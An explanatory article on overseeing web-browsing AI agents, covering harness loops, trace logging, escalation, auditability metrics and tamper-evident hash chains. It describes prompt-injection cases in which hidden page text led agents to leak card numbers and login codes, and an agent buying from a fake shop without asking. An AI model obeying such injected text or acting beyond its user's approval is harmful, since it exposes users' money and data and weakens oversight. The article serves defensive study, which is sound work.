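# Oversight, logging and escalation for autonomous web-browsing agents

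## What is a web-browsing agent, and what does overseeing one involve?

A web-browsing agent is a language model that operates a web browser. It chooses and carries out actions on pages, such as clicking, typing and submitting forms, with little or no human input at each step. Perplexity's Comet is a browser with an agent built in, while Claude in Chrome and Gemini in Chrome add one to Chrome. Programmers can also build their own with a framework such as Browser Use. People use these agents to search, fill in forms, shop and manage their accounts, and researchers use them to gather data.

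*The Oversight Fallacy*, a 2026 primer by Passi and Singh from the research institute Data & Society, defines oversight as supervising agents so that people can recognise and deal with the agents' failures. A browsing agent's decisions come from a model that nobody can read the way a programmer reads a program, so anyone checking them has to work from the outside, using the records that the surrounding software keeps, the actions it blocks and the questions it passes to a person.

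The discussion below uses a constructed example. A researcher gives a browsing agent a list of forty museums and tells it to record each one's standard adult admission price in a spreadsheet, with the address of the page where it found the price. The agent runs in her own browser, where she is logged in to her accounts and has a saved payment card. Most of the museums list the price on a page for visitors, but three sites present obstacles that her instructions don't cover. One covers that page with a cookie banner until the visitor accepts or refuses tracking. Another shows prices only to people who log in to an account. A third shows the price only on its checkout page, after the visitor has picked a date and put a ticket in the basket.

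### The loop

The model acts on the browser only through the harness, ordinary software that feeds pages to the model, executes the actions it returns, and can block, pause or record them. OpenAI's developer guide, *Computer use*, compares the harness to the "hands on the keyboard and mouse" and describes a cycle that begins when the developer's program sends the task to the model. The model replies with one or more actions, and the harness runs them in order, captures the new state of the screen and sends it back. The cycle repeats until a reply contains no further action. Anthropic's documentation for Claude, *Computer use tool*, calls this the "agent loop" and notes that it repeats without user input. In one turn of the museum task, the harness might send the model the home page, receive an action to click the link about visiting, click it, and send back the visitors' page.

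The harness can send a page to the model as page code, an accessibility tree or a screenshot. Page code comes from the DOM, the tree of elements that the browser builds for every page. The accessibility tree is a shorter description, made for screen readers, that gives each element's role and label. In an example from *Building Browser Agents* (2025), one form field for a weight in kilograms took over a hundred lines of page code but only a few lines of accessibility tree. With either kind of text, the harness attaches an identifier to each element, and the model names the identifier in its action. With a screenshot, the model returns the coordinates of a point on the screen. Many agents use both text and screenshots, partly because site owners often leave the accessibility information incomplete.

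The choice affects oversight because it determines what information the model had. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) notes that an agent working from screenshots may have to scroll before it can select a button further down the page, while an agent working from text may receive that button at once. Text input also has gaps, and *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) points out that the accessibility tree omits a hidden form field even though the browser submits it with the rest of the form. A reviewer who opens the museum's page in her own browser therefore sees something different from what the model received.

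Errors can also occur between the model and the page. *WebFovea* (2026) divides each turn into four stages: the harness has to parse the model's reply correctly, the intended action has to happen, the model has to learn what happened, and it has to have the information it needs next. If a click lands beside the button, the harness is at fault and the model's decision may have been good, but a harness error and a bad decision look identical in the finished spreadsheet. Batching makes this worse. Both OpenAI and Anthropic let a model return several actions in one reply, and the model gets no new page between them, so if the first click misfires, only the harness can stop the rest.

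### Why nobody can read the policy

A conventional scraper is a program that collects data from web pages by following rules written in its code. For example, it might open an address, copy the number from the element labelled "adult", and write "missing" if there is no such element. Anyone who can read the code can predict what the scraper will do at a login wall.

A browsing agent has no such line to read. *Probe to Act* (2026) describes its behaviour with a formula equivalent to

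$$(a_t, r_t) \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid o_t, H_{t-1}, q, s)$$

Here $a_t$ is the action at step $t$ and $r_t$ is the reasoning text the model writes alongside it. The inputs are the system prompt $s$ (the developer's standing instructions), the user's instruction $q$, the history of earlier steps $H_{t-1}$ and the current page $o_t$. The policy $\pi_\theta$ maps these inputs to what the agent does next, and $\theta$ is the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. The tilde means the model draws its action from a probability distribution, so the same inputs can lead to different actions on different runs.

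A person can read everything to the right of the bar but can't read the weights $\theta$ as a list of rules. At the login wall, the agent might write "missing", look for the price on a travel site, open an account with the researcher's email address, or sign in with a password saved in the browser. Its choice depends on the weights, the prompt and the context together.

The harness also partly determines what is in the agent's context. According to *Probe to Act*, most harnesses keep only recent actions and rationales and discard earlier pages. The text-based harness in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) caps its input at 26,000 tokens (fragments of words) and replaces the oldest turns with a short summary when a run would exceed this limit. Suppose the agent finds a note at the twelfth museum that printed prices exclude a booking fee.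 Whether the agent still takes that note into account at the thirtieth museum depends on a summary that the researcher probably never reads.

Moving an agent's rules from code into a prompt can make its behaviour richer but harder to predict, as an experiment on the social network X shows. Researchers who audit platforms have long used "sock puppets", accounts they control themselves, and have usually driven them with scripts. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, drove 1,120 of them with a language model, GPT-4o, over 24 days in November 2024. For each post on the page, the model received the text and a description of a persona (age, gender, place, political type and so on) and returned one of four actions: like, follow the author, read the replies, or ignore. Browser automation carried out the choice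 and the software logged it. The team argues that scripted accounts behave in a "flat", predictable way. The model gave the accounts richer behaviour, but nobody can work out from the persona description which posts an account will like.

Morosini and colleagues treat the prompt as the agent's policy. This works for their study because every account used the same model with its randomness setting at zero, and they only needed behaviour to stay constant while they varied what the platform could observe. In general, though, the policy also depends on the model, so the same persona text given to a different model makes a different policy. Their prompt also contained a decision rule, a written instruction for a given case, which told the agent to take at least one active step every five posts. A script would apply such a rule every time, but a prompt only makes the behaviour more likely, so an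 overseer has to check the log to see whether it happened.

### What the web adds

Much of this applies to any agent built on a language model, including one that edits code on a programmer's machine. But the web makes oversight harder in several ways of its own.

A web page can change during the seconds a model often needs to produce its next action. Prices and availability refresh, and login sessions and one-time codes expire. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, describe the Forbes home page, where an advertisement loads shortly after the rest of the page and partly covers it, so a click meant for an article can land on the advertisement. They tested ten popular open-source agents and found the problem to be widespread. In the museum task, the log may therefore contain a screenshot showing one price and a click made after the price had changed. A reviewer who opens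 the page a week later may find neither price.

Third parties write much of what the agent reads. Iqbal cites measurements showing third-party content on 92% of pages, with a median of 66 third parties per site among the thousand most popular sites. Browsers track which party's code may access what. But once a harness converts the page into text or an image, the model receives an advertisement and the museum's own checkout button as the same kind of input.

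This makes prompt injection possible, in which someone places text in a web page or document to make the agent follow their instructions instead of its user's. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), the launch post for an early web-browsing agent, mentions that such text can be hidden from people in invisible elements or metadata. It also needs no code, so the filters that protect sites against malicious scripts let it through. Iqbal reports cases in which text hidden on Reddit got agents already in public use to give away their users' card numbers and one-time login codes. Training models to resist these attacks makes them succeed less often but doesn't stop them entirely. OpenAI's developer guide tells harness builders to count only the user's own instructions as permission and to treat everything on the page as untrusted. That rule is sound, but the model receives both as input and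 can't reliably tell them apart.

The agent may also be acting as its user. Browser security assumes that a human is behind each action. For example, browsers block pop-ups until the user does something, and they display a site's address so that the user can notice a fake. Iqbal recounts a test in which researchers asked Comet to buy an Apple Watch from a fake Walmart shop. Comet could pay because the browser had a saved address and card, and in some runs it filled these in and completed the purchase within seconds, without asking.

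Some actions cannot easily be undone. *WebOperator* (2025) separates actions that change only the temporary state of a page, such as scrolling or ticking a box, from "destructive" ones that change something lasting, such as submitting a form. *Step-Aligned Script Generation with Verification and Recovery for Web Automation Testing* (2026) lists saving, sending, paying and permanent deletion as points from which software cannot simply go back. Papers differ on where the boundary lies. *WebGuard* (2025) rates adding an item to a cart as a minor, reversible act, but under the definition in *WebOperator*, a basket stored on the museum's server is a destructive change, and so is the cookie that stores the visitor's answer to the banner. The test in *WebOperator* is whether software can restore an earlier state, while the one in *WebGuard* is whether the user would object. The user's objection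 seems the better test for oversight, since an agent that stopped for every cookie would stop at a large share of the forty museums.

### Recording, monitoring, escalation and audit

Four functions do most of the work of oversight, and they differ in when they act and so in what they can prevent.

While the agent runs, the harness writes events to a log. The ordered record of one run (pages, actions, results and any reasoning text) is called a trace. Logging doesn't prevent anything by itself, but it has to happen during the run because later analysis can't recover what the harness did not store, such as the contents of a checkout page.

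A live monitor is a rule or model that examines actions or pages during a run and can raise an alarm or pause the run. It can prevent harm if it intervenes before an action is carried out. The harness is the natural place for a monitor because every action passes through it. A rule there could refuse any click that would submit a payment, regardless of what the model returned or what text had influenced it. A monitor that only raises an alarm after the click is much less useful, at least on a checkout page.

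Escalation pauses the agent's run until a person makes a decision or a time limit expires. The simplest form is confirmation, in which the agent asks its user to approve one action. Escalation can prevent the specific action under review, but only if the need for a human decision is detected and the person understands what is at stake.

An audit after a run cannot prevent errors in that run, but it lets people correct the data, establish who was responsible and stop the same failure from recurring. It also catches errors that checking the output alone would miss. In a biology laboratory where Passi and Singh did fieldwork, an agent had to compare the movement of a group of fruit flies with a light on and with it off. Its figures fell within the accepted tolerance and would have passed, but when the scientists went through its steps, they discovered that it had used a single fly to represent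 the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the group's average. Similarly, a web-browsing agent could copy a museum's ticket price from a reseller whose price happened to be correct that day. Such reviews are laborious, however. Passi and Singh cite a run in which Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, produced 7,230 words of messages while answering one question about the birthplaces of American presidents.

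Passi and Singh divide the subject a little differently, adding steering, which means setting limits and instructions before a run starts. Steering belongs here because it changes how much is left to oversee. If the researcher gives the agent a fresh browser profile with no accounts and no card, she can worry much less about the checkout page, but the agent won't be able to get past a login wall.

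Products differ in how much control users have during a run. OpenAI told users of its 2025 agent "you're always in control", because the agent asked permission before consequential actions and they could interrupt it. Passi and Singh object that a pause button is of little use to someone who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to press it. Users let these agents make decisions as well as carry out tasks, and an agent may depart from what they meant when planning or carrying out the task. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) surveyed thirty agents, five of them browser-based, and found no way for users to intervene during a run in two of those five, Comet and the Browser Use agent. They relied on public documents up to the end of 2025 and did not test the products, so they may have missed some controls. Where the finding holds, users can only set limits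 before the run and check whatever the log contains afterwards.

### Accountability, auditability and auditing

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, distinguish three terms that people often use interchangeably. Accountability is the goal, and it means that an auditor can determine whether the system followed the rules and assign responsibility if it did not. Auditability is a property of systems that produce, preserve and expose enough trustworthy evidence to make accountability possible. Auditing is the process of reconstructing what happened from that evidence and reaching a verdict.

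Suppose the researcher had added a rule that the agent must not submit any form without her prior approval. This rule is checkable, meaning that an auditor can determine mechanically from a record whether the agent followed it. A month later, a museum writes to her about an unpaid booking in her name. The auditor goes through the trace, finds the submission and looks for an approval before it. If the harness logged every click but no approvals, the auditor cannot tell whether the agent broke the rule. The system was not auditable in that respect, and nobody can fairly say whether the fault lies with the researcher, who may have approved the booking and forgotten, or with the agent and the people who built it.

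The paper's central claim, "No agent system can be accountable without auditability", is close to a tautology given its definitions. The more substantive parts are the five conditions that a record has to meet and the argument that ordinary tools do not meet them. A dashboard can show that something happened but omit the approvals, or allow the record to be altered undetected. Blocking a dangerous action reduces the immediate risk, but someone may still need to explain the block, and the actions that went through still need a trace. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence comes from tools they built themselves and that they have not yet carried out a complete audit of a single deployed system.

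Their framework also holds that an audit should examine actions (requests, file operations, approvals) rather than the model's internal state. If that is right, an outsider can check a browsing agent without being able to read its policy, because the outsider can see in the record whether a form was sent without approval. Passi and Singh set a stricter requirement, that an overseer verify both that the software carried out its actions without error and that the model directed the appropriate ones. The record of actions seems to be enough for the booking, but it is not enough for the forty prices, because an agent could enter a museum's weekday price where the researcher wanted the weekend one without breaking any rule she wrote down.

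## What should be recorded while an agent browses?

To check one of the forty prices, the researcher needs to know what the museum's page showed when the agent read it. To settle a dispute over a booking, she needs the form the agent sent and any approval she gave. No single component holds all of this, because her approval passes through the harness, the page exists only in the browser, and the booking exists only on the museum's server.

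### Four places to keep a record

The first place to record an agent's activity is the harness, whose log can contain exactly what the model received and returned, including any reasoning text. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) examined the files left behind by OpenClaw, an agent that people direct through chat, and found session files that pair each tool call with its result. For another system in the study's comparison, investigators recovered no structured record of tool calls because its developers had dropped runtime logging. But when an agent clicks, the harness log shows only that the harness sent the click command to the browser. It won't show whether an advertisement moved under the pointer or a script on the page sent the researcher's email address to another company.

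The browser can store the page itself, the network requests it makes, and screenshots. Several companies that rent out browsers for automated programs combine these into a session recording that a person can replay. Cloudflare's *Session recording* documentation describes a recording made up of DOM changes, mouse and keyboard events, and navigation, rather than video. A player rebuilds the page from these using rrweb, an open-source library. Developers can also retrieve each tab's network requests, with headers, payloads, status codes and timing. They have to switch recording on when the session starts, and a recording lasts two hours at most. AWS's *browser session recording* collects much the same material, adds console messages, and saves everything in the customer's own storage.

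A rebuilt page has gaps. Cloudflare's replays show canvas elements (areas that a script draws on) as blank and omit the content of any iframe (a page embedded in a page) from another domain. Some museums use an iframe to embed a ticket shop run by another company, so the recording would be missing the price. Cloudflare also masks the contents of all input fields by default.

Browserbase, another company, used the same library and gave it up. By its own account, replays were often incomplete or "subtly wrong" while looking correct at first glance. A session replayed days later could show data from the day of the replay, because parts of the rebuilt page fetched fresh content. Browserbase now captures an image whenever the screen changes meaningfully and assembles the images into video, with a separate stream for each of up to ten tabs. It is phasing out the older replay, according to its *Session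 recording (rrweb)*. The company is promoting its replacement and gives no error rates, but the failure it describes would matter a great deal here, because a reviewer who saw the current price in a replay of an older session might mark a correct entry as wrong.

A third place to record is the network boundary, where software outside the agent intercepts its traffic. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, cites AgentSight, which attaches probes to the encryption layer and the operating system's kernel. When an agent submits an encrypted form, an ordinary network device would see little beyond the name of the site. Because the interception happens outside the agent, a bug in the harness doesn't remove the record. But the traffic carries little information about the agent. One page can set off dozens of requests, and nothing in them marks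 which one followed from the model's decision and which came from the page's own scripts.

Finally, the visited site can keep its own log. The experiments in *Whose Agent Are You?* used a purpose-built site that wrote two log files a day, one of incoming connections and requests and one of interaction events on the page. A museum's server also has the best evidence of whether a booking exists. Browser recordings lack that evidence, and Hyperbrowser, another browser provider, warns that its recordings leave out server logs and database changes.

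However, the museum cannot see the researcher's prompt or her approval, and it may not know that an agent was involved. According to *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026), agents can use nearly all the same routes to a site as people and conventional bots, and a script can pose as an agent. *FP-Agent* (2026) compared browser fingerprints, which are technical details that a browser reveals to a site, such as fonts and screen size. The Atlas agent, Browser Use and Claude shared fingerprints, while Comet stood out on Windows because it reported the font Gill Sans. Even if the museum identified the product correctly, it would not know who had instructed the agent or what it had been told to do.

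### One click, three kinds of evidence

Suppose the agent reaches the museum that shows prices only at checkout, picks a date, and clicks "Add to basket". The form has a hidden field, on by default, that adds a £2 donation to the total.

A screenshot taken just before the click shows the chosen date and whether a banner covered the button. If the harness marks the click's coordinates on the image, a reviewer can also check whether the click landed on the button. The screenshot doesn't show the donation field or anything further down the page. If the agent works from text, the reviewer needs that text as well.

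A saved copy of a page's state includes hidden fields, button labels and the address a form would be sent to, but it is a less reliable record of how the page looked. To find out whether an advertisement covered a button, someone has to render the page again, and the images and style files it depends on may have changed by then.

A text summary might read "Added one adult ticket to the basket to see the price." That is short, easy to search and true, but it omits the donation. If the model wrote the summary, anything it overlooked when it acted will probably be missing from the summary too. Summaries are useful for finding the right place in the fuller records, but they are poor evidence of what happened on the page.

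The saved page state is the most useful of the three for this click, because without it the researcher could record a price that is £2 too high and never find out why. A screenshot may be enough for a price that the agent read off a page.

### The survey's ten criteria

Wang and colleagues divide log design into three questions (where to log, what to log and how to log) and break these down into ten pass-or-fail criteria. The examples in the right-hand column apply the criteria to the museum task.

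| Criterion | What the log has to do | Museum example |
|---|---|---|
| Where: execution | Link the events that belong to one run | Every step carries the same run number |
| Where: invocation | Record individual calls to models or tools | Each model call and each click |
| Where: communication | Record exchanges between agents or components | A message passing the login wall to a second agent |
| What: execution context | Keep the changing state of each agent or part of the workflow | The agent is at museum 33, with a ticket in the basket |
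| What: input and result | Keep the content of inputs and outputs | The page text sent to the model, and its reply |
| What: runtime metadata | Keep times, delays, token counts or costs | The model took six seconds to reply |
| What: reasoning | Keep plans or rationales that the agent wrote out | "I need a ticket in the basket to see the price" |
| What: permission information | Keep what the agent was allowed to do | The rule on forms that applied to this click |
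| How: integrated instrumentation | Capture events from inside the agent's software | The harness writes an entry at each click |
| How: boundary interception | Capture events from outside, at a gateway or system boundary | A proxy stores the request |

The survey applies these criteria to sixteen logging studies. Most systems record inputs, outputs, timing and context, but far fewer record reasoning or permissions. Wang and colleagues explain that software can capture a click or a reply as it happens, but someone has to deliberately expose a rationale or attach a permission to an action. They also find that few systems combine logging inside the agent's software with interception from outside.

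The gap in permission information seems more serious for oversight, because the dispute over the booking depends on it. It also looks easier to close, because a harness that enforces a rule already has the rule and could record it. Filling the gap afterwards is much harder. A tool called Watson reconstructs an agent's likely reasoning from its inputs and outputs, but the survey treats the result as inference because the original agent never wrote it. Similarly, the researcher's current settings may differ from those that applied a month ago.

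These results come from research systems, several of them built for coding agents, so commercial browsing agents may do better or worse. The criteria are also easy to meet, because they test only whether a log contains a given kind of information. A system that stored a one-line rationale for every tenth action could count as recording reasoning.

### Parent and child events

In a flat list of several thousand events, a reviewer can't easily tell which request followed from which decision. Structured tracing makes this easier by nesting events. In OpenTelemetry, a widely used open standard for recording what software does, each recorded operation is a "span" with a start, an end, an identifier and the identifier of its parent operation. The visit to museum 33 could be a parent span that contains one span for each turn, and each turn could contain a model call and a click. If the harness also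 links network requests to clicks, a reviewer can trace the request that created a booking back to the model's reply.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines standard fields for agents, including the agent's name and version, a conversation identifier, the model the developer requested and the model that generated the response. The last two can differ because developers often request a model by a general name and the provider chooses the dated version.

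The default logging settings leave out much of what an overseer needs. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends recording a tool's name but makes its arguments and result optional, with a warning that they may contain sensitive information. A trace made with the defaults would show that the agent used its click tool at 14:07 and that the tool reported no error, but not what the agent clicked. OpenTelemetry still labels these conventions as in development, so the fields may change.

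*AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) describes software that adds this kind of tracing to an existing agent without changing its code. The software wraps each of the agent's public functions in a recorder. When the agent calls a function, the recorder writes a "start" event with the function's name, a summary of its arguments and the time. It then runs the original function and writes either a "complete" event, with the duration and a summary of the result, or an "error" event. These are all "operational" events. If a model's reply contains a marked section of reasoning, the recorder stores that separately as a "cognitive" event. "Contextual" events record contact with outside systems such as websites and databases. All events share a trace identifier, so a reviewer can match a piece of reasoning to the function call around it.

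The design is limited as a basis for oversight. "Complete" means only that the function returned, so a click that lands on an advertisement can also count as complete. Summaries of arguments may omit important details, such as the donation field. AlSayyad and colleagues also designed the recorder so that a logging failure never stops the agent. That makes sense for debugging, but it lets an agent submit a form without any record of it. For forms and payments, it seems better for the harness to block any action it can't log. The paper claims low overhead but reports no measurements of it.

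Honeycomb, which sells tools for analysing traces, warns that an error in a child span may never reach its parent, and advises developers to pass the error status of failed tool calls up to the parent. Otherwise the span for museum 33 could appear successful even though the click inside it failed, and a researcher who checked only the top-level spans would have no reason to open it.

### One complete log entry

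The entry below records the same click on "Add to basket", but in a run where the researcher has forbidden the agent to submit forms without her approval and the harness enforces that rule. All values are invented.

| Field | Entry | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 5 October 2026, 14:07:31.482 UTC | Harness |
| Run and event | Run 192, event 417; parent event 409 (museum 33) | Harness |
| Model version | Requested "example-large"; answered by "example-large-2026-08-14" | Model provider's reply |
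| Prompt version | System prompt 4, task prompt 7; full text stored separately | Harness |
| Page address | Museum 33's ticket site, path /tickets/adult | Browser |
| Page state | Text sent to the model, captured 14:07:24.903; screenshot and page copy, captured 14:07:31.480 | Harness and browser |
| Action | Left click | Model's reply |
| Target | Button "Add to basket"; would submit date = 17 October, adults = 1, donation = yes (hidden field) | Browser |
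| Reasoning text | "I need a ticket in the basket to see the price." | Model's reply |
| Permission in force | Rule 3: no form submission without the researcher's prior approval. Applies to this click. Browser profile: the researcher's own, with a saved card | Harness |
| Approval | Requested 14:07:31.610; no answer by the time limit, 14:12:31.610 | Harness |
| Result | Click not carried out; no form request from this tab up to the time limit; price left blank | Harness and browser's network record |
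| Redactions | Email address in page header, replaced with "EMAIL-1" | Harness |

The page state has two capture times because the model took six and a half seconds to reply, and the page could change in that time. A reviewer who saw only the later copy might blame the model for ignoring something that had not loaded when the model received the page.

The approval field has an entry even though no approval arrived. If the harness left the field empty, an auditor couldn't distinguish a request that went unanswered from an approval that the harness failed to log. The result draws on both the harness log, which shows that the harness held back the click, and the browser's network record, which shows that no form was sent. If the two disagreed, the auditor would know to look for a fault in the harness.

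The log entry proves that the model wrote the reasoning text, but not that the text explains the click. The entry is only as reliable as its protection against later changes, since anyone who can edit the approval field can change the outcome of the dispute.

### Storage, privacy and redaction

Full records take up a lot of space. If the agent takes fifteen turns at each museum and each screenshot is one megabyte, the run produces 600 screenshots totalling 600 megabytes, most of which nobody will ever open. Browserbase reports that customers replay only about 8% of sessions, so its system can turn the first thirty seconds of a session into video immediately and process the rest only if someone watches it. This saves computation, but the company still has to store the images until then.

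Privacy is the harder problem. The researcher's browser is logged in to her accounts, so a screenshot can capture her name, home address or a one-time login code. Network records can be worse, because request headers often contain session cookies, the tokens that keep a user logged in. Someone who copies one from the log may be able to act as her until the session expires. This makes a detailed log a target for thieves, so Browserbase protects each segment of its videos with a short-lived access token.

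OpenTelemetry's conventions have become more cautious about recording prompts and replies. An older version of its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations* allowed software to capture them as long as users could switch capture off, and gave privacy as one reason for the switch. The newer version recommends leaving capture off unless the user turns it on. Developers can record no content, record it in the trace, or store it elsewhere and put only a reference in the trace. OpenTelemetry recommends the last option for live systems with sensitive data, because the operator can then set separate access rules for the content. That would suit the museum run, where a technician investigating a crash needs the times and error codes but not the researcher's address.

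Redaction reduces the exposure but can also destroy evidence. At the museum with the login wall, the agent might open an account with the researcher's email address or an invented one. If the recording masks every input field, the replay won't show which address it used. Masking data in one record may also leave it exposed in another. Cloudflare masks input fields in its replays, but its network record includes request payloads, which normally contain whatever was submitted in a form, and the documentation describes no masking there.

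A better method for many fields is to replace each value with a consistent label, such as "EMAIL-1" in the entry above. A reviewer can then see that the address in the form matches the one in the page header without learning what it is, and the researcher can store the key separately. The log can omit passwords and card security codes entirely, since an auditor needs to know that the agent entered them but rarely needs the values. Screenshots are more difficult because the software has to find the sensitive text inside an image, and it may miss some or cover up the price. Using a fresh browser profile, where the task allows it, keeps much of this data out of the log.

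A developer could also record less. As future work, Wang and colleagues propose finding the smallest sufficient record by withholding one kind of record at a time and testing whether the analysis still works. In the meantime, a developer could reasonably keep full page copies for forms and for pages where the agent found a price, and only a short entry for each scroll. But the harness would have to recognise in advance which pages will matter. A note about booking fees might be on a page with no price, and the researcher would discover that she needed it only when a price looked wrong. She could instead keep everything until she has checked the spreadsheet and then delete most of it, but until then the log would contain more of her personal data than she needs.

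## When is a record good enough to judge the agent by?

Nian and colleagues propose five conditions that an auditor can use to test whether a record would support a defensible verdict. They wrote a position paper, so these conditions are not an established standard.

### The five conditions

The proposal starts from what a verdict has to contain:

$$V = (s, c, \nu, r, \sigma)$$

Here $s$ is the action under audit, $c$ is its context, $\nu$ is the finding (comply or violate), $r$ is the person or component responsible, and $\sigma$ is the protection on the record. In the dispute over the unpaid booking, $s$ is submitting the booking form and $c$ includes any earlier refusal. Each condition supplies one of the five elements.

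| Condition | Auditor's question | Main metric |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Action coverage rate: the share of relevant actions that appear in the record |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Lifecycle phase coverage: the share of the run's phases, such as retries and approvals, that the record shows |
| Policy checkability | Did the agent keep the rules? | Structural policy decidability rate: the share of rules that the record can settle either way |
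| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Attribution completeness: the share of relevant actions with a full chain from the software that acted back to the person who gave the task |
| Evidence integrity | Is the record trustworthy? | Integrity strength: a scale with four levels |

"Policy" in these names means a written rule, not the agent's own policy. The framework covers only checkable rules, so it can handle "no form is submitted without prior approval" but not "record the price that a typical visitor would pay".

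Each condition also has a second metric. For action recoverability, it is record fidelity, the share of the necessary fields that the record preserves for each action it contains. A log that shows the agent used its click tool, but not what it clicked, has full coverage but very low fidelity. For lifecycle coverage, the second metric is gap burden, the total length of the missing phases, because a log that covers nine phases out of ten could be missing one step or a thousand.

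Nian and colleagues leave three of their ten metrics out of their definition of auditability: the delay before a violation becomes detectable, the average length of the recovered chain of responsibility, and the time it takes to verify the log. They exclude these because a record that is slow to check can still be good evidence. A run counts as auditable if the other seven metrics all meet thresholds that the deployer sets. The paper gives no guidance on where to set them.

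### Scoring the museum run

Suppose the researcher counts three kinds of action as relevant: writing a price to the spreadsheet, submitting a form, and answering a request for approval. During the run the agent writes 40 prices and submits 5 forms, and she answers 5 requests. The harness logs the prices and the forms but not her answers. The action coverage rate is the number of relevant actions with at least one field in the record, divided by the number of relevant actions that took place:

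$$\text{ACR} = \frac{40 + 5}{40 + 5 + 5} = \frac{45}{50} = 0.90$$

Record fidelity is an average over the 45 actions in the record. Suppose the log has every field needed for each price. For each form an auditor needs four fields (the time, the site, the submitted data and the site's response), and the log has only the first two:

$$\text{RF} = \frac{40 \times 1 + 5 \times 0.5}{45} = \frac{42.5}{45} \approx 0.94$$

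Both scores look good even though the log contains none of the approvals and doesn't show what the agent submitted. This is because the researcher counted the forty harmless spreadsheet entries as relevant. Without them, both scores would be 0.50. Nian and colleagues let the deployer choose which actions are relevant, so an operator could raise its score by adding actions that are easy to log. Separate scores for each type of action would be more informative, at least for forms and payments.

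Another problem is that the denominator counts what actually happened, which an auditor can't learn from the log alone. She wouldn't know that five approvals are missing, so she wouldn't know to divide by 50. Nian and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem for lifecycle coverage, where a record may not distinguish a phase that never occurred from one that the software failed to log. They suggest that explicit markers at the start and end of each phase might help, but the problem also affects action coverage and attribution. These metrics therefore seem most useful for testing a harness in a staged run, where the tester knows every action in advance. In a real dispute, the auditor would need a second record to compare with the first.

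### Undecidable verdicts

The decidability rate doesn't have this problem, because it depends only on the rules and the record. Suppose the researcher wrote two rules: every price must come with the address of its page, and the agent may not submit a form without her prior approval. She can tell from the log whether the agent followed the first rule but not whether it followed the second, so the rate is one half.

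Nian and colleagues allow three verdicts for a rule: comply, violate and undecidable. Each rule depends on a set of fields. By their Proposition 1, the verdict is undecidable if the record lacks one of those fields for every step that could bear on the rule.

To check whether the agent followed the approval rule, the auditor needs to know which form the agent submitted and when, what the researcher answered and when, and which form the answer concerned. The harness logged the first two fields for all five forms and the other three for none. The auditor therefore cannot determine whether the agent complied or violated the rule, because the log would look the same whether or not the researcher had approved. Logging another hundred thousand scrolls and mouse movements would not help, because those events would not record the researcher's answers.

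Deciding a rule requires all of its fields, so a rule cannot be decided if the log always omits one of them. Nian and colleagues concede that this is "not a deep result", but it matters in practice because developers usually fix the log format before a run, and omitting one field makes every rule that depends on it uncheckable. Wang and colleagues similarly conclude from their survey of agent logging that detailed logs don't necessarily provide sufficient evidence.

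If the format does include approvals but the log has no approval entry for the booking, the missing entry can be good evidence that the agent never asked. This requires the harness to log every request and every outcome, including timeouts. If a logging failure could have lost the entry, the auditor still can't reach a verdict. The auditor would want evidence that the harness was logging normally at that moment, such as an unbroken sequence of event numbers.

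The proposition can miss submissions that remain undecided, and it can also leave a clear violation undecidable. If the log contains an approval for one form but not for the other four, the proposition doesn't apply, because the approval field appears somewhere in the record, yet those four submissions are still undecided. Now suppose the rule also banned submissions after 6 p.m. A form sent at 7 p.m. would break the rule whatever the researcher had answered, but under the paper's definition the missing approval field makes the whole rule undecidable. An auditor can avoid both problems by splitting compound rules into single conditions and judging each submission separately.

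### Hash chains and signatures

A complete log still needs protection against later changes, including changes by the agent if it can write to the log's folder. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) reports that the cybersecurity centre of NIST, the American standards institute, has identified the integrity of audit trails as a gap and wants logs that agent systems can't tamper with.

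Nian and colleagues rank log protection on four levels. At level 0 the log has no protection, so anyone with access can change an entry undetected. At level 1 the log is append-only, so nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no cryptography ties them together. At level 2 a hash chain links the entries. At level 3 the system also digitally signs entries or batches of them.

A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any text into a short string called a digest. The same text always gives the same digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share one. In a hash chain, the digest of each entry also covers the digest of the entry before it:

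$$h_i = H(e_i \,\|\, h_{i-1})$$

Here $e_i$ is the content of entry $i$, $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ joins the two pieces. The table shows a chain for the disputed booking, with invented digests cut to four characters.

| Entry | Content | Previous digest | Own digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:07 Agent asks to submit the booking form | 0000 | a41c |
| 2 | 14:09 Researcher refuses | a41c | 7e02 |
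| 3 | 14:10 Harness submits the booking form | 7e02 | d95b |

In this version of the story, the harness has a fault and sends the form despite the refusal. An employee of the company that built the harness later changes entry 2 to "Researcher approves". When the auditor recomputes the digest of entry 2, she gets 1b6f, but entry 3 still contains 7e02, so she knows someone has altered the log. The employee could write 1b6f into entry 3, but that would change entry 3's digest, and in a longer log it would no longer match the digest stored in entry 4.

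However, the employee could recompute every digest to the end of the log. The hash function is public, and hashing a few thousand entries takes less than a second. The auditor would notice only if she had a digest from the original chain, for instance because the harness had emailed d95b to the researcher that afternoon.

Signing a record makes it harder to rewrite, because only the holder of the private key can produce a valid signature. Anyone with the matching public key can check that signature. Nian and colleagues write that signing lets a third party verify a record without relying on the original system. That claim seems too strong when the company under suspicion holds the private key, since it could rewrite the record and sign it again.

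Neither method can show that an entry was true when the harness wrote it. If a bug had made the harness write "Researcher approves" in the first place, every digest and signature would be valid. They would also be valid if the harness had never written entry 2, because entry 3 would then follow directly from entry 1. Signing an old log doesn't fix this, because a signature can reveal only changes made after signing.

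### Agent Flight Recorder

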